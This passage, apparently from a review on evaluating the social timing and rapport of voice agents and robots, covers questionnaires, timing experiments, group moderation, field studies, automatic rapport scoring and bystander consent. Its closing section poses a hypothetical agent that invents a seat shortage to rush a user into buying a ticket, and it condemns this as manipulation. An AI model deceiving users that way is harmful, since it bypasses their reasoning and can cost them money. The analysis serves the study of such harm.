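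To choose the items, the researchers had 288 people each watch one of four videos, including a game of ping-pong with a robot and a robot insulting someone, and rate 27 candidate words. They found two sets of words that people tended to rate alike, although Tickle-Degnen and Rosenthal had described three components of rapport. Viewers barely distinguished attentiveness from coordination, so the scale is poorly suited to separating an agent that ignores people from one that listens but mistimes its replies.

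At a museum in Chicago, 44 visitors told a small robot about a personal problem in three messages. A hidden operator controlled the robot. For some visitors it nodded after each message and said something sympathetic about their situation. For the others it kept still and said something like "please go on to the next part".

The sympathetic robot scored 3.44 for rapport and the curt one 2.37. The effect size was 1.61 on Cohen's *d*, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of individual scores. A value of 0.8 is conventionally considered large. Because there were so few visitors, the true value could plausibly be from 0.9 to 2.3.

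This shows that the scale can detect a big difference, but the two robots differed in both nods and words, so we can't tell which mattered. Visitors ended each message with "and that's it", and the robot replied promptly in both versions, yet the curt robot scored 0.72 points lower for coordination. A low coordination score is therefore not good evidence of bad timing, as an agent that says nothing kind may also get one.

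An agent's rapport score is more informative when compared with a human's. In *Development and Validation of Engagement and Rapport Scales for Evaluating User Experience* (2025), for example, human tutors scored higher than an AI agent on both engagement and rapport.

Rapport scores between people can be very high, however. In *Validation of a Multi-level Self-Report Rapport Scale*, Reverdy, Silem and Cassell (2026) had 30 groups of four strangers plan things together, such as a weekend in Paris. Afterwards, everyone rated their rapport with each of the others. The averages on two versions of the scale were 5.7 and 5.9 out of 7. The participants may have enjoyed themselves, but people may also hesitate to give a low rating to someone they have just met. Either way, scores this high leave little room for a better partner to score higher.

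Partners' ratings were also only weakly correlated (0.11 across 180 pairs), and the correlation was small enough to be due to chance. Rapport is supposed to be shared, but a questionnaire records only one person's experience of it, and with an agent there is no second person to ask. Ratings made at the end also rely on memory, so first and last impressions can dominate them.

### Watching what people do

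Outside observers have less reason to be polite than participants do. In *Multimodal Rapport Estimation in Real-World HRI*, Sakuramoto, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) trained three people to rate videos of customers chatting with a robot in a Japanese drugstore, using an eight-item version of the CCR scale. The ratings were mainly for testing whether software could estimate rapport. Customers who walked off while the robot was talking scored low, and those who laughed and asked questions scored high.

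The three raters' average score had a reliability of 0.85, where 1 is perfect. That implies a reliability of only about 0.65 for a single rater, so a study with one rater would get a much noisier measure. The researchers left out sessions in which customers said fewer than two things, probably including some of those with the weakest rapport.

Observers can judge rapport only from how people behave, which can mislead them. A customer may walk off because a bus is coming, and someone may smile through an evening they hate. Reverdy and colleagues cite earlier studies in which observers' ratings of rapport were not very consistent with participants' own. Neither set of ratings is simply correct, because participants know what they felt, but observers can notice things that participants forget or prefer not to report.

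Behavioural measures depend less on opinion. Researchers can time how long people talk, record whether they come back, or judge how much they reveal. In *From Small Talk to Rapport* (2026), human raters label how much participants disclose in each remark to a robot, and participants separately report how much they think they disclosed.

Behaviour and feelings don't always change together. At the museum, visitors smiled, leaned in and made eye contact more with the sympathetic robot (*d* = 1.52). But they disclosed only slightly more to it (*d* = 0.29), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers had asked everyone to describe a personal problem, which may have left the robot little influence over how much they said.

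Returning to an agent is a natural sign of a good relationship, but measuring it takes more than one session. People also return because the agent is useful, or because it is the only way to book an appointment. Novelty can affect all of these measures at once. Somebody who has never met a robot may talk longer, smile more and give higher ratings because the experience is new, an effect that will have gone by the fifth meeting.

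### The same nods at the wrong moments

This disagreement between questionnaires and behaviour appeared in an early experiment on timing. For *Creating Rapport with Virtual Agents*, Gratch, Wang and colleagues (2007) built an on-screen character that listened while a person retold the story of a short film. The character did not understand the words, but it nodded at certain patterns of pitch in the speaker's voice and copied shifts in posture. Speakers believed they were seeing a human listener's movements.

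To isolate timing, the researchers recorded the character's movements with one speaker and replayed them to another. The second speaker saw the same kinds of nods about as often, but the nods were unrelated to what the speaker was saying. A third group of speakers talked to a person face to face.

On a scale from 0 to 8, speakers rated their rapport at 5.04 when the listener's nods were well timed, 4.79 when they were badly timed and 5.53 when the listener was a person. The difference between the first two scores could be due to chance.

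Gratch and colleagues compared 12 pairs of speakers. Both speakers in a pair saw the same sequence of movements, one live and the other replayed. Speakers used fillers such as "um" 3.8 times a minute when the nods were well timed and 6.1 times when they were not. The researchers concluded that timing matters, even though speakers did not report a clear difference.

The evidence is weaker than it looks. Across all 24 speakers in each condition, the rates were nearly the same, at 5.7 and 6.1. The effect appears only in the 12 pairs, which the researchers drew at random because some recordings had gone to several speakers. They also tested about 20 measures, so one or two could have been significant by chance.

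The number of words people say is even harder to interpret. In the team's earlier experiments, people said more to the responsive character than to an unresponsive one, which the researchers took as a sign of engagement. But in the 12 pairs, people said more to the badly timed listener, 459 words against 299. A speaker may go on because the listener seems interested or because the listener doesn't seem to have understood, and the word count alone doesn't show which.

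### Delays and backchannels in newer agents

Agents that can hold a free conversation let researchers vary timing more realistically. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents*, Maslych, Hmaiti and colleagues (2025) had 54 people at a university talk to nine characters in virtual reality, such as a hotel receptionist and a museum guide. The characters took 1.5, 4.0 or 6.5 seconds to reply. During the wait they did nothing, displayed a loading symbol with a sound, or made a thinking gesture and said something like "Hmm, let's see". Each person experienced all nine combinations, and the researchers varied which character was assigned to each one.

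The table gives effect sizes as partial eta squared, the share of variation in a rating that one factor accounts for after the effects of the other factors are removed.

| What people rated | Effect of delay | Effect of what filled the wait |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the reply | 42.2% | 8.1% |
| Good impression | 12.7% | 2.3% |
| Feeling absorbed | 10.7% | 2.2% |
| Willingness to talk again | 7.4% | 1.1% |
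| Competence | 6.5% | 1.7% |
| Discomfort | 2.1% | 0.6% |

People noticed the delay, but it changed their opinion of the character much less. When nothing filled the wait, increasing it from 1.5 to 4.0 seconds clearly lowered only the speed rating. At 6.5 seconds, every rating was worse than at 1.5. The "hmm" made the two longer waits seem shorter but did not clearly improve any other rating, and the loading symbol had no clear effect.

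These results are of little use for judging current voice agents, whose makers compete to cut response delays by fractions of a second. The shortest delay tested here was several times the typical gap between human speakers. Participants also pressed a button when they had finished talking, so a character never had to detect whether a pause ended a turn. A fair test of a full-duplex model would need shorter delays and no button.

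Gedeus, Good and colleagues (2026), in *TANDE*, varied the backchannels of an on-screen character. Thirty-six young adults each talked about emotional matters with three versions of the character, one that only nodded, one that nodded and said "mhm", and one that gave no backchannels. The same language model generated the replies in all three versions, with the same instructions to be warm and reflective.

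The versions did not differ significantly in rapport, empathy or engagement. Gedeus and colleagues suggest that what an agent says may matter more than how it listens. This fits the museum experiment, where a robot that changed its words as well as its nods had a very large effect. But a study the size of theirs would often miss a difference smaller than about half a standard deviation, so backchannels could still have a modest benefit.

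The character's timing may also have made its backchannels ineffective. The researchers took the average rate from recorded human conversations, about eight backchannels a minute, and had the character produce them at slightly irregular intervals, regardless of what the person was saying. Both kinds of backchannel therefore resembled the badly timed nods in the 2007 study. The experiment is evidence against adding nods and "mhm" at a preset rate, but it doesn't show whether well-placed ones would help.

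### Preferring a new product to an old one

OpenAI had people compare GPT-Live with Advanced Voice Mode, the turn-based system that GPT-Live replaced in ChatGPT. They had matched conversations of five to ten minutes with each, then said which they preferred overall and judged turn-taking, interruptions, flow and naturalness. OpenAI says they "strongly preferred" the new models. According to *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*, raters preferred GPT-Live-1 75.7% of the time and the smaller GPT-Live-1 mini 69.2%.

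Asking people to compare two systems directly avoids some of the problems with questionnaires. A polite person can rate both systems five out of five, but in a direct comparison they have to choose one. A conversation of five to ten minutes is also long enough for a mistimed interruption to matter.

A preference for GPT-Live over its predecessor doesn't show how good either system is. If people found the old system irritating, they could prefer a mildly irritating successor in three comparisons out of four. OpenAI published no comparisons with rivals such as Thinking Machines' model or Gemini.

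The reason for the preference is uncertain too. GPT-Live listens while it speaks, but OpenAI also gave ChatGPT remastered voices and a more capable background model at launch. Better answers and a nicer voice might well have led raters to judge that the conversation flowed better. OpenAI could have measured the effect of full-duplex timing by comparing two versions of GPT-Live with the same voice and background model, one of which had to wait for silence before speaking.

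Regular ChatGPT users were probably also used to the old system, so an agent that murmured "mhm" may have pleasantly surprised them. It is unclear whether they would still like it after a month.

### An agent that corrects people in meetings

*Jarvis*, unlike these other experiments, had the agent decide whether to join a conversation between people, in 14 Zoom meetings about research papers. The agent reads the paper before the meeting and follows the discussion. If somebody gets a fact wrong or can't find one, the agent waits briefly and speaks if nobody else supplies the right answer.

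Twenty-three volunteers took part. A researcher led every meeting and made deliberate mistakes from a prepared list, such as saying "about 10 times" when the paper said 200. The volunteers knew there would be mistakes but not what they were. Nine meetings had three people and five had two. These figures match the total of 23 volunteers only if they include the researcher, so five meetings had just one volunteer each.

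The agent decided to intervene 164 times. It made 139 of these decisions (85%) within two turns of the problem, and what it planned to say was at least partly correct in all but one case. The table shows who dealt with each kind of problem first.

| Problem | Number | Agent | People | Nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted mistakes | 84 | 52 | 10 | 22 |
| Volunteers' own mistakes | 32 | 19 | 4 | 9 |
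| Questions and missing facts | 107 | 84 | 5 | 18 |

Together, the agent and the people resolved 74% of the planted mistakes and 72% of the unplanned ones. The similarity is reassuring, because a researcher might unintentionally plant mistakes that are easy for the agent to catch.

The 85% covers only the occasions when the agent decided to speak, so it excludes the problems that the agent missed. It also measures the decision to speak rather than the speech itself. When the agent had to wait for permission, the median wait was 6.5 seconds and the longest was over two minutes. Of the 164 planned interventions, 30 never reached the group, yet the agent gets credit in the table for every one it generated. Every meeting included the agent. People corrected only ten planted mistakes before it did, but they might have caught more if it had been absent.

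In the first part of each meeting, the agent spoke as soon as it found an opening. In the second, it raised a virtual hand and waited for the researcher to call on it. Ratings rose from 3.57 to 4.70 on a five-point scale where higher meant less intrusive. Of the 23 people who gave a preference or said it depended, ten chose the raised hand, five chose direct speech and eight said it depended. If people who chose one of the two methods were really divided equally, a split at least as uneven as ten to five would still occur about three times in ten.

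The raised hand always came second, so people may have liked it better partly because they had got used to the agent. Ten times, somebody gave the correct fact while the agent was waiting, and the agent then only repeated it. But a raised hand lets a group decide whether a correction is worth the embarrassment. One volunteer said that hearing corrections "over and over" was "a little embarrassing". At the kitchen table, a light on the device could replace the raised hand, and Maya could ignore it until she and Tomas had finished arguing.

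### Robots in groups

Researchers have also used robots to try to influence who takes part in a conversation. For *Moderating Group Conversation Dynamics with Social Robots*, Grassi, Recchiuto and Sgorbissa (2024) took the humanoid robot Pepper to a middle school in Genoa, where each of 75 groups of four pupils talked with it for 15 minutes.

In 15 of the groups, Pepper did not try to steer the conversation. In another 30, it addressed the least active pupil, which it identified by averaging each pupil's share of recent speaking time and share of recent words. A pupil with 10% of the time and 14% of the words would score 12%, and Pepper asked its next question to the pupil with the lowest score. In half of these 30 groups, Pepper ignored anyone else who answered, and in the other half it replied to them and then asked the quiet pupil again. In the remaining 30 groups, it tried to connect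 pupils who rarely spoke after one another.

Without steering, the most talkative pupil had recently spoken for an average of 40 seconds more than the quietest. When Pepper addressed the least active pupil, the gap was 8 seconds in the strict version and 7 in the lenient one. When it tried to connect subgroups, the gap was about 20 seconds. The lenient version did as well as the strict one, so a robot apparently doesn't need to ignore anyone to even out a conversation.

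However, the researchers scored Pepper on almost the same quantity that it used to guide its behaviour. The experiment shows that pupils went along with the robot, but it doesn't show that the quiet ones felt included. Some may have been shy and disliked the robot picking them next. A rapport questionnaire would have helped, as would asking the quiet pupils whether they had wanted to say more. Ruth, too, might be silent because nobody lets her speak or because she is happy to stay out of the conversation.

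Jung, Martelaro and Hinds's *Using Robots to Moderate Team Conflict* (2015) is the closest experiment to the quarrel between Maya and Tomas. In 57 teams, an actor posing as a team member attacked either a colleague's work on the task or the colleague personally, and a robot either responded to the attack or didn't. The researchers expected the response to reduce conflict, but after personal attacks it made teams more aware of the conflict. When the robot didn't respond, teams tended to play the insult down.

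An evaluator who looked only for calm would count this against the robot, even though a team that ignores an insult may still be upset by it, just as a simulated party who gives in may still be angry. To find out whether acknowledging an insult helps, researchers would need to observe how the team gets on afterwards.

In *Understanding LLM Intervention Explanations in Multi-Party Human–Robot Interaction*, Spitale, Nigro and Cross (2026) used a language model to decide after each turn in a conversation whether a robot should speak, and to explain each decision in writing. Sixty-six students, in 24 groups of two or three, had to divide the rooms and rent of an imaginary flat with the help of two robots. In some groups both robots encouraged agreement, and in others one challenged people's proposals.

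The model intervened in 467 of 610 decisions (77%). The rate was almost the same with two agreeable robots (78%) as with one challenger (76%). The model's explanations were most often about moving the group towards agreement (202 cases). Another 167 were about balancing participation, and more than half of those were about letting people finish their thoughts.

These explanations are the model's justifications for its choices and may not reflect how it made them. Spitale and colleagues deliberately avoid calling them reasoning. The explanations also don't show whether the students wanted to hear from a robot after three turns out of four, since an explanation can cite encouraging quiet members even when the group wants the robot to stop.

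### Why 300 people can count as 188

Counting the people or the decisions makes these group studies look larger than they are. If Maya and Tomas quarrel all evening, the mood may lead all three friends to give the agent low ratings. Ratings from three people in separate groups would provide more information.

The usual correction uses the within-group correlation, which measures how alike the members of the same group are compared with people in general. It is 0 if they are no more alike than strangers from different groups and 1 if they all give the same answer. For *n* people in groups of *m*, with a correlation of *r*,

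effective sample = *n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

For 300 people in groups of four, with a correlation of 0.2 within groups, the effective sample size is 300 ÷ (1 + 3 × 0.2), or about 188. A researcher who treated the participants as independent would report a margin of error about a fifth too narrow and might mistake a chance difference for a real one.

A within-group correlation of 0.2 is realistic. Reverdy and colleagues found 0.25 for ratings of rapport between pairs within their groups of four. If individual scores were equally correlated, 300 people in groups of four would provide about as much information as 171 independent people.

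Some measures, such as the gap between the most and least talkative pupil, have only one value per conversation. For that measure, the Genoa study has 75 observations, with 15 for each way of steering. The difference between 40 seconds and 7 or 8 seconds is probably large enough to detect with a sample this small, but a subtle effect on rapport might not be.

The problem is worse when researchers count events. Spitale and colleagues' 610 decisions came from 24 groups, about 25 in each. If decisions within a group had a correlation of only 0.1, the 610 would carry about as much information as 177 independent decisions. Researchers should recruit more groups, since recording each group for longer adds much less information, and analyse the results with a method that accounts for the grouping.

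### What random assignment can establish

Correct sample sizes deal with chance, but not with differences between the people in each condition. If lively groups happened to meet one version of a robot and shy groups another, the versions could seem to differ even if they didn't. Random assignment prevents this from happening systematically. Gratch and colleagues assigned speakers by coin toss, and Spitale and colleagues assigned whole groups at random. Any difference between the conditions too large to be chance must then come from what the researchers changed.

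Random assignment is the main strength of an experiment, and observational studies of agents in everyday use seldom have an equivalent. When every participant tries every version, varying the order provides a similar safeguard, as in the study of delays. The Zoom meetings had neither safeguard, so the comparison of the raised hand with direct speech is weaker evidence than the count of corrected mistakes. Grassi and colleagues divided their groups equally between the robot's policies but do not describe random assignment.

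Most of these conversations were first meetings, and randomly assigning people to short sessions can't show how they would respond after a long acquaintance. A pause that bothers someone in the first five minutes might not bother them after a month, and an "mhm" they like at first might come to irritate them.

The participants were also unrepresentative. In the study of delays, their average age was 22, and 17 of the 54 had never used virtual reality. The 23 people in the Zoom meetings mostly had technical backgrounds. Those who regularly used voice assistants were keener to have the agent in their own meetings (4.0 out of 5, against 2.8 for those who never used them). Older people, or people who distrust AI, might react differently to the same timing.

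The stakes were also low because the flat was imaginary and nobody had to live in its smallest room, whereas Maya, Tomas and Ruth will have to get up for the flight they book. A stronger experiment would randomly assign households to one of two versions of an agent and follow them for several months. It would need many households, because at a within-group correlation of 0.2, the three friends would provide only about as much information as two independent participants.

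## Deployed agents observed in use

Observing agents in places such as museums and shops can show what people do when no researcher has given them a task. A visitor might speak to the agent, then chat about something else with a friend who joins them. One of them might joke about the agent before they leave without filling in a form. Causes are harder to identify in these settings because the people who stop to talk differ from those who walk past.

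Many of the difficulties arise because people arrive together. Tanjim, Mayen and colleagues (2026), in *The Individual-Targeting Assumption*, reviewed 63 studies of robots and virtual agents that take the initiative around groups. In 38 of them (60%), the agent treated people as separate targets, responding to each person's gaze, position or speech but ignoring how they related to each other. Such a robot may mistake a glance at a companion for a loss of interest, or address one person before the group has settled whether it wants to talk. It can also leave the person it isn't addressing feeling excluded.

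Almost all the designs that took account of the group did so only once the robot was part of the conversation. In 24 studies the robot had to join or approach an existing group, and none of these had it account for the group as a whole before making contact. These figures describe how researchers design robots and don't measure how often robots fail in public.

### A plural "you" in a museum

*Are We Generalizing from the Exception?* (Müller, Jeschke and Richert, 2025) tested whether groups are more satisfied when an agent addresses them in the plural. In English, "How can I help you?" works for one person or several, but a German speaker has to choose between "dir" (one person) and "euch" (several). An agent that says "dir" to a family therefore seems to be ignoring most of its members.

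Two agents answered visitors' questions near the entrance of the Deutsches Museum Bonn in 2024, first a robot head and later an on-screen character. A camera system detected whether more than one person was present. One version of each agent switched to the plural for groups, while the other always used the singular. Afterwards, visitors rated 11 aspects of the conversation, such as its flow and the agent's likeability, from 1 to 5. The analysis covered 188 people, 113 who had met the robot and 75 who had met the character.

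Addressing groups in the plural made no significant difference with either agent. Müller and colleagues calculate that 188 people gave them a 63% chance of detecting an effect of the size they assumed, and that they would have needed about 270 for the usual 80% chance. But the size they assumed matches the differences they observed with the robot, where groups addressed in the plural were, if anything, slightly less satisfied. The calculation therefore gives no reason to think a larger study would have found a benefit.

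Visitors may not have noticed the change. Most groups were pairs, some conversations began with one visitor and gained another later, and an answer about the weather may not contain the word "you". The researchers did not ask whether people had felt addressed as a group. They suggest that an agent may also need gaze and timing to show that it is aware of everyone.

The field questionnaire also took a lot of work. The researchers offered small gifts, gave children colouring pages so that their parents could finish the form, and used their own notes on who was present to correct visitors' answers about whether they had been alone. They balanced the two versions across days instead of assigning visitors at random, so the crowds may have differed between versions.

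### Reading single conversations closely

Conversation analysts transcribe recordings in fine detail, including pauses, gaze and gestures, to work out how each participant responded to what came before. This can help show what happened when the agent said "dir" to a family, which an average satisfaction score can't. *Everything Counts* (Rudaz, Broth and Mlynář, 2025) applies this method to recordings of the robot Pepper in a French museum in 2022 and of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode in everyday use in 2025.

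In the museum, a man here called Tom is talking to Pepper while Ana watches. He says goodbye and wishes it a good day. Pepper asks whether he has to leave, and he apologises and says he does. They wish each other a good day, and Pepper asks again whether he has to leave. Tom says goodbye a third time with "salut", which in French can mean either "bye" or "hi", and Pepper replies "hello". By now Tom and Ana are talking to each other. When Ana says she has exactly the same thing at home, Pepper interrupts her with "What?" Tom and Ana ignore it and walk out.

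Pepper treated any speech it detected as a turn that required an answer, whoever the speaker was addressing. Tom and Ana had already adapted to this. When Tom spoke to the robot, he leaned forward and raised his voice, and when he spoke to Ana, he turned towards her and spoke quietly.

People were more careful around ChatGPT, whose microphone picked up more. In one recording, it teaches a beginner a card game while two more experienced players listen. It recommends ten cards each. One of the experienced players mouths "three" and holds up three fingers, and the other whispers. They seem to be correcting the agent's advice without triggering another reply.

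A third recording shows Emma, who is visually impaired and has never used a voice agent, learning to do this. She asks ChatGPT to read her a newspaper. She acknowledges what it has said five times with a word such as "yes" or "okay", and each time it stops partway through its next sentence. After the fifth, she twists her mouth and clicks her tongue. For the remaining minutes, she makes no audible acknowledgements, and the agent no longer stops mid-sentence.

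A graph of these failures over time would make the agent appear to improve, although only Emma had changed. Average error rates can hide this adaptation because they include only the errors that occur, not the effort people make to avoid them. An evaluator who saw only the second half of Emma's conversation might conclude that the agent handled backchannels well, when she had stopped producing any.

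Close reading can't show how common any of this is. Rudaz and colleagues present three episodes from 111 recordings and say that these give limited grounds for generalising. One of the card players was the researcher who made the recording. But close reading can identify behaviour, such as the whispering, that a larger study can then count. GPT-Live, which replaced Advanced Voice Mode, rarely stopped for a backchannel when He and colleagues tested it, so Emma's problem may be disappearing. The tests with several speakers showed that it is harder to work out whether a remark is meant for the agent.

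### Estimating rapport automatically

It is impractical to transcribe a year of museum visits in this detail, and few visitors fill in questionnaires. Software that estimates rapport from recordings could cover every conversation. In their drugstore study, Sakuramoto and colleagues tested how well such software works in public.

The small humanoid robot stood near the shop's entrance for 32 hours over six days. A hidden human operator spoke through it and controlled its gestures and gaze, so the rapport ratings partly reflect the operator's social skill. The researchers recorded 131 sessions and kept 62. They dropped sessions with little speech, sessions with preschool children, and sessions with four or more people, because large groups often talked among themselves. That left 97 people to rate, 69 of whom came in a group.

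The three observers' rapport ratings averaged 3.77 out of 5 for people on their own, almost the same for people in pairs, and 3.39 for people in threes. The drop is weak evidence that larger groups have less rapport with a robot. Only 13 of the 97 people were in threes, and the study's totals imply they came from five groups, so one or two unenthusiastic families could account for the drop.

To judge the software, Sakuramoto and colleagues used the concordance correlation coefficient. An ordinary correlation shows whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, but it ignores whether one set is consistently higher. The concordance correlation also falls when the averages or the spreads differ:

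concordance = 2 × *r* × *s*₁ × *s*₂ ÷ (*s*₁² + *s*₂² + (*m*₁ − *m*₂)²)

Here *r* is the ordinary correlation, *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the standard deviations of the two sets of scores, and *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their averages. If observers' ratings average 3, the software's average 4, both have a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation is 0.9, then the concordance is 2 × 0.9 ÷ (1 + 1 + 1), or 0.6. The software ranks people almost correctly but scores them a point too high on average. If the averages matched, the concordance would be 0.9. If the averages matched but the software's scores were closer together, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the concordance would be 0.72.

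The best single model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached 0.62 with the transcript, sound and video. Averaging its transcript-only scores with those of a smaller sound model and a smaller video model raised the figure to 0.66. This combination was off by about half a point on average. Its ordinary correlation was 0.72, so most of the remaining disagreement was about which people had more rapport rather than the general level of rapport.

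These figures measure agreement with the observers. Nobody asked the customers how they felt, so the software may have learned to reproduce the observers' mistakes. People also labelled who said each line of the transcripts, which a fully automatic system would have to do itself in a noisy shop.

*The 2026 ACII Dyadic Conversations (DaiKon) Workshop & Challenge* (Tzirakis, Baird and colleagues, 2026) sets the related task of tracking rapport throughout a conversation. A running score distinguishes a steady conversation from one that starts warmly and ends in a quarrel, even when their average rapport is the same. The challenge uses 945 two-person conversations, totaling 743 hours, in five main languages. Each score covers a 30-second window, and a new window starts every 15 seconds.

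The organisers' baseline reached a concordance of 0.68 from sound, 0.26 from video and 0.59 from both. Human ratings would have cost too much, so a language model, Qwen2.5-72B, produced the reference scores. The 0.68 therefore measures how well one model reproduces another's scores, and does not show that software can track rapport slightly better than it can rate a drugstore visit. Qwen received transcripts and descriptions of the speakers' voices but no video, which gave the sound-based baseline an advantage. The organisers also smoothed the scores, which spreads a sudden drop, such as when someone takes offence, over the surrounding windows.

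Two other studies compared software's ratings with people's own. In *When Robots Rate Their Own Interactions*, Lockwood, Mahmud and colleagues (2026) gave five language models the transcripts of 25 older Swedish adults talking to a robot. Each model took the robot's part and rated statements such as "The human appeared to enjoy talking with me." The correlations with the people's own ratings were between 0.46 and 0.72 for enjoyment, and between −0.44 and −0.67 for how comfortable, rather than strange, people had found the conversation.

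The models gave nearly the same ratings every time, so their comfort scores were reliable, but they weren't valid. Lockwood and colleagues suggest that people can enjoy a conversation and find it strange at the same time, and that the models rated curiosity about the robot as comfort. That would explain why the models failed to detect the strangeness, but failing to detect a feeling should produce a correlation near zero, not a strongly negative one. Perhaps the most engaged people did find the conversation strangest, although an error in reversing the scale would produce the same pattern.

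A live trial with four members of the laboratory offers some support for the first explanation. Two of them discussed consciousness with the robot and afterwards rated the conversation 5 out of 5 for strangeness, while the robot's model rated it 1. When another participant said they no longer wanted to talk, the model lowered its enjoyment rating from 4 to 2. Its ratings seem to have reflected only the reactions that participants voiced.

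The other study used data from the robot in Bonn. Schiffmann, Jeschke and Richert (2025), in *Classification of User Satisfaction in HRI with Social Signals in the Wild*, tried to identify dissatisfied visitors from their posture, facial expressions and distance from the robot. Their best method classified 98% of 46 visitors correctly, compared with 67% from labelling no visitor as dissatisfied. But they tried many combinations of methods and settings on these few visitors, and seem to have chosen the ten most useful measurements before setting any visitor aside for testing, which would inflate the result. They also used only sessions in which the visitor was mostly alone, because a second person disturbed the measurements.

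An operator could reasonably use such software to choose which recordings a person should review. Sakuramoto and colleagues warn against basing decisions about individuals on the estimates alone. Laws on inferring emotion may also restrict the use of these estimates.

### What usage logs leave open

Every deployed agent can keep a log of when conversations start and end, what it said, how quickly it replied and which users came back. These logs are good evidence of delays, crashes and repeated requests, but much weaker evidence of rapport, because rapport is only one of several reasons people keep talking.

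Conversation length can mislead as a measure of engagement. In the drugstore, half of the conversations lasted 40 seconds or less, and the longest lasted nearly four minutes, but somebody who finds out where the plasters are and leaves after 12 seconds may be entirely satisfied. Confusion can also make a conversation longer. Tom had to say goodbye to Pepper three times, and Emma's conversation had extra turns because ChatGPT kept stopping.

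Regular use is just as ambiguous. The log of somebody who talks to an agent every night would look the same whether they enjoy its company, have nobody else to talk to, or want to stop and find it difficult.

In *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points* (Sumida, Saeki and colleagues, 2026), 24 students had ten daily conversations of about five minutes each with a voice agent that could refer back to earlier conversations. They rated each conversation afterwards. Students enjoyed a conversation more when it felt natural and pleasant, but this did not predict how much they would enjoy the next one. Students who felt that the agent remembered and understood them were more comfortable talking about personal matters the next day, and that comfort was associated with greater enjoyment.

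In 21 of 202 cases, enjoyment also fell sharply from one session to the next. The students kept coming because the study scheduled their sessions, so a count of sessions would not have shown these drops. The researchers also analysed the students' words, voices and faces, but detected only some of the sudden changes. People who use an agent by choice might stay away after a bad session, which a log would show, but people who depend on it might keep using it.

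Logs are also kept by account, not by group. A log might record Maya, Tomas and Ruth at the kitchen table as a single user who talked for 20 minutes. If Ruth said nothing, it would contain no trace of her. Operators could learn more by asking a random sample of users a short question, including some who left early and some who aren't the account holder.

### What an evaluation should disclose

Negi and colleagues examined 136 works on voice agents published up to October 2026. Of the 91 that evaluated agents, only 13 checked outside records or the actions an agent had taken. Twenty-six of the 91 covered how an agent behaves with several people, and only two of those checked whether the agent had changed anything outside the conversation. Both used only speech that was not meant for the agent, so they could show that it had rightly changed nothing, but not that it had carried out a request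 from one member of a group.

These counts are approximate. An AI assistant proposed many of the classifications and one author accepted them in batches, and a check that a work didn't mention counts as not made. The shortage is still too large for a few errors to explain.

Negi and colleagues propose a reporting standard called TRG, for timing, recovery and grounded outcome, with a fourth part for groups. For an agent that books the friends' flight, a report would have to cover the following:

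- **Timing.** How long the agent took to reply, between which two points and under what conditions, and how slow the slowest replies were. If the agent chooses when to speak, the report should also say whether its timing suited the situation and who judged this.
- **Recovery.** What happened after a disruption. If Tomas interrupts with a question about luggage, the agent should return to the booking with the right date and flight. Falling silent promptly is not enough.
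- **Grounded outcome.** Evidence from outside the agent, such as the airline's record of the booking. If the friends were only discussing flights, the evidence should show that the agent booked nothing.
- **Multi-party conduct.** Whether the agent spoke and stayed silent when it should have, knew who had said what, and acted or shared information only with permission. Tomas saying "just book it" may not entitle the agent to charge Maya's card.

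The grounded outcome matters because partial measures can make an agent look better than it is. In a published report on the voice model NemotronLabs VoiceChat, the model scored 82.5% for choosing the right tool but got the whole call right, including every detail, only 33% of the time. Negi and colleagues checked that report, two others, and ten chosen at random against the standard, and none complied.

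Complying with TRG makes a report complete, but doesn't show that the agent is good. TRG doesn't require researchers to report any measure of rapport or whether people consented to the recording. Field researchers should also report how many people they lost at each stage and why. The drugstore study does this, so readers can see that more than half of the sessions are missing from the results.

### Consent from people nearby

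The agents in Bonn stayed idle until a visitor pressed a button to consent to data processing. Pressing it clearly signals that visitor's consent, but a friend who joins a minute later may not know about the recording. The meeting agent *Jarvis* appears under its own name in the list of participants, and its designers treat joining the meeting as consent. A kitchen has no such list to show visitors that an agent is present. Maya may have accepted the agent's terms months ago, but Ruth, who has come round to plan a holiday, may never have seen them.

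*Overhearing LLM Agents* (2025) cites a survey in which fewer than half of respondents would be comfortable with an always-listening device recording in private spaces. A light on the device may not be enough to tell people they are being recorded. According to *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026), people who wore camera glasses reported that others found the recording indicator hard to notice or interpret, so the wearers had to explain it. The review *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026) lists other proposals, such as asking for consent on the spot, letting bystanders opt out, and telling them how long the recording will be kept and whether it leaves the device.

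Another approach is to capture less speech. *Listening Alone, Understanding Together* (Basu and Ranganathan, 2026) describes an assistant that listens only to its owner. When it lacks the other half of a conversation, it infers what it can or queries the other person's assistant. *Protecting Bystander Privacy via Selective Hearing in Audio LLMs* (2025) instead trains models to refuse to answer questions about what bystanders said. This protects bystanders from users who ask about them, but the model still receives their speech.

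A personal assistant could avoid much of the problem by listening only to its owner, but an agent meant to help a group has to hear everyone in it. If the agent heard only Maya, it could not tell that Ruth had gone quiet or that Tomas was getting angry. An agent that listens for such things needs everyone's consent.

Even when people consent to an agent hearing them, what it may repeat remains unsettled. In the experiments in *Who Is Talking to the Agent?* (2026), giving an agent the profiles of two users led it to respond about the intended person more often, but also to use more details that this person had not revealed in the conversation. Suppose Maya has told the agent privately that she is short of money. If the agent tells Tomas that this is why she wants the 6 a.m. flight, it may well end the argument, but it will also reveal something she chose not to tell him.

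## When rapport becomes manipulation

Suppose Ruth is about to pay for a plane ticket and stops halfway through a sentence. An agent with good social timing will notice her hesitation. It could tell her that the airline holds fares for 24 hours, so she can decide tomorrow, or it could tell her just as warmly that only two seats are left. Both replies are well timed, and she might report the same rapport after either. But if the agent invented the shortage to hurry her, the second reply is manipulation, which means influencing people by deceiving them or exploiting a weakness, so that they do not choose freely.

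A rapport score can't separate these two agents, because it measures how the conversation felt, not what the agent was trying to achieve. Trying to change someone's mind is not wrong in itself. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) distinguishes manipulation from rational persuasion, which offers people facts and reasons and leaves them to weigh these. It treats an attempt to bypass someone's reasoning as a harm even if it fails, and counts a further harm if the person then acts against their own interests. On this view, the agent wronged Ruth by lying about the seats, whether or not she pays.

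### Closeness depends on the label

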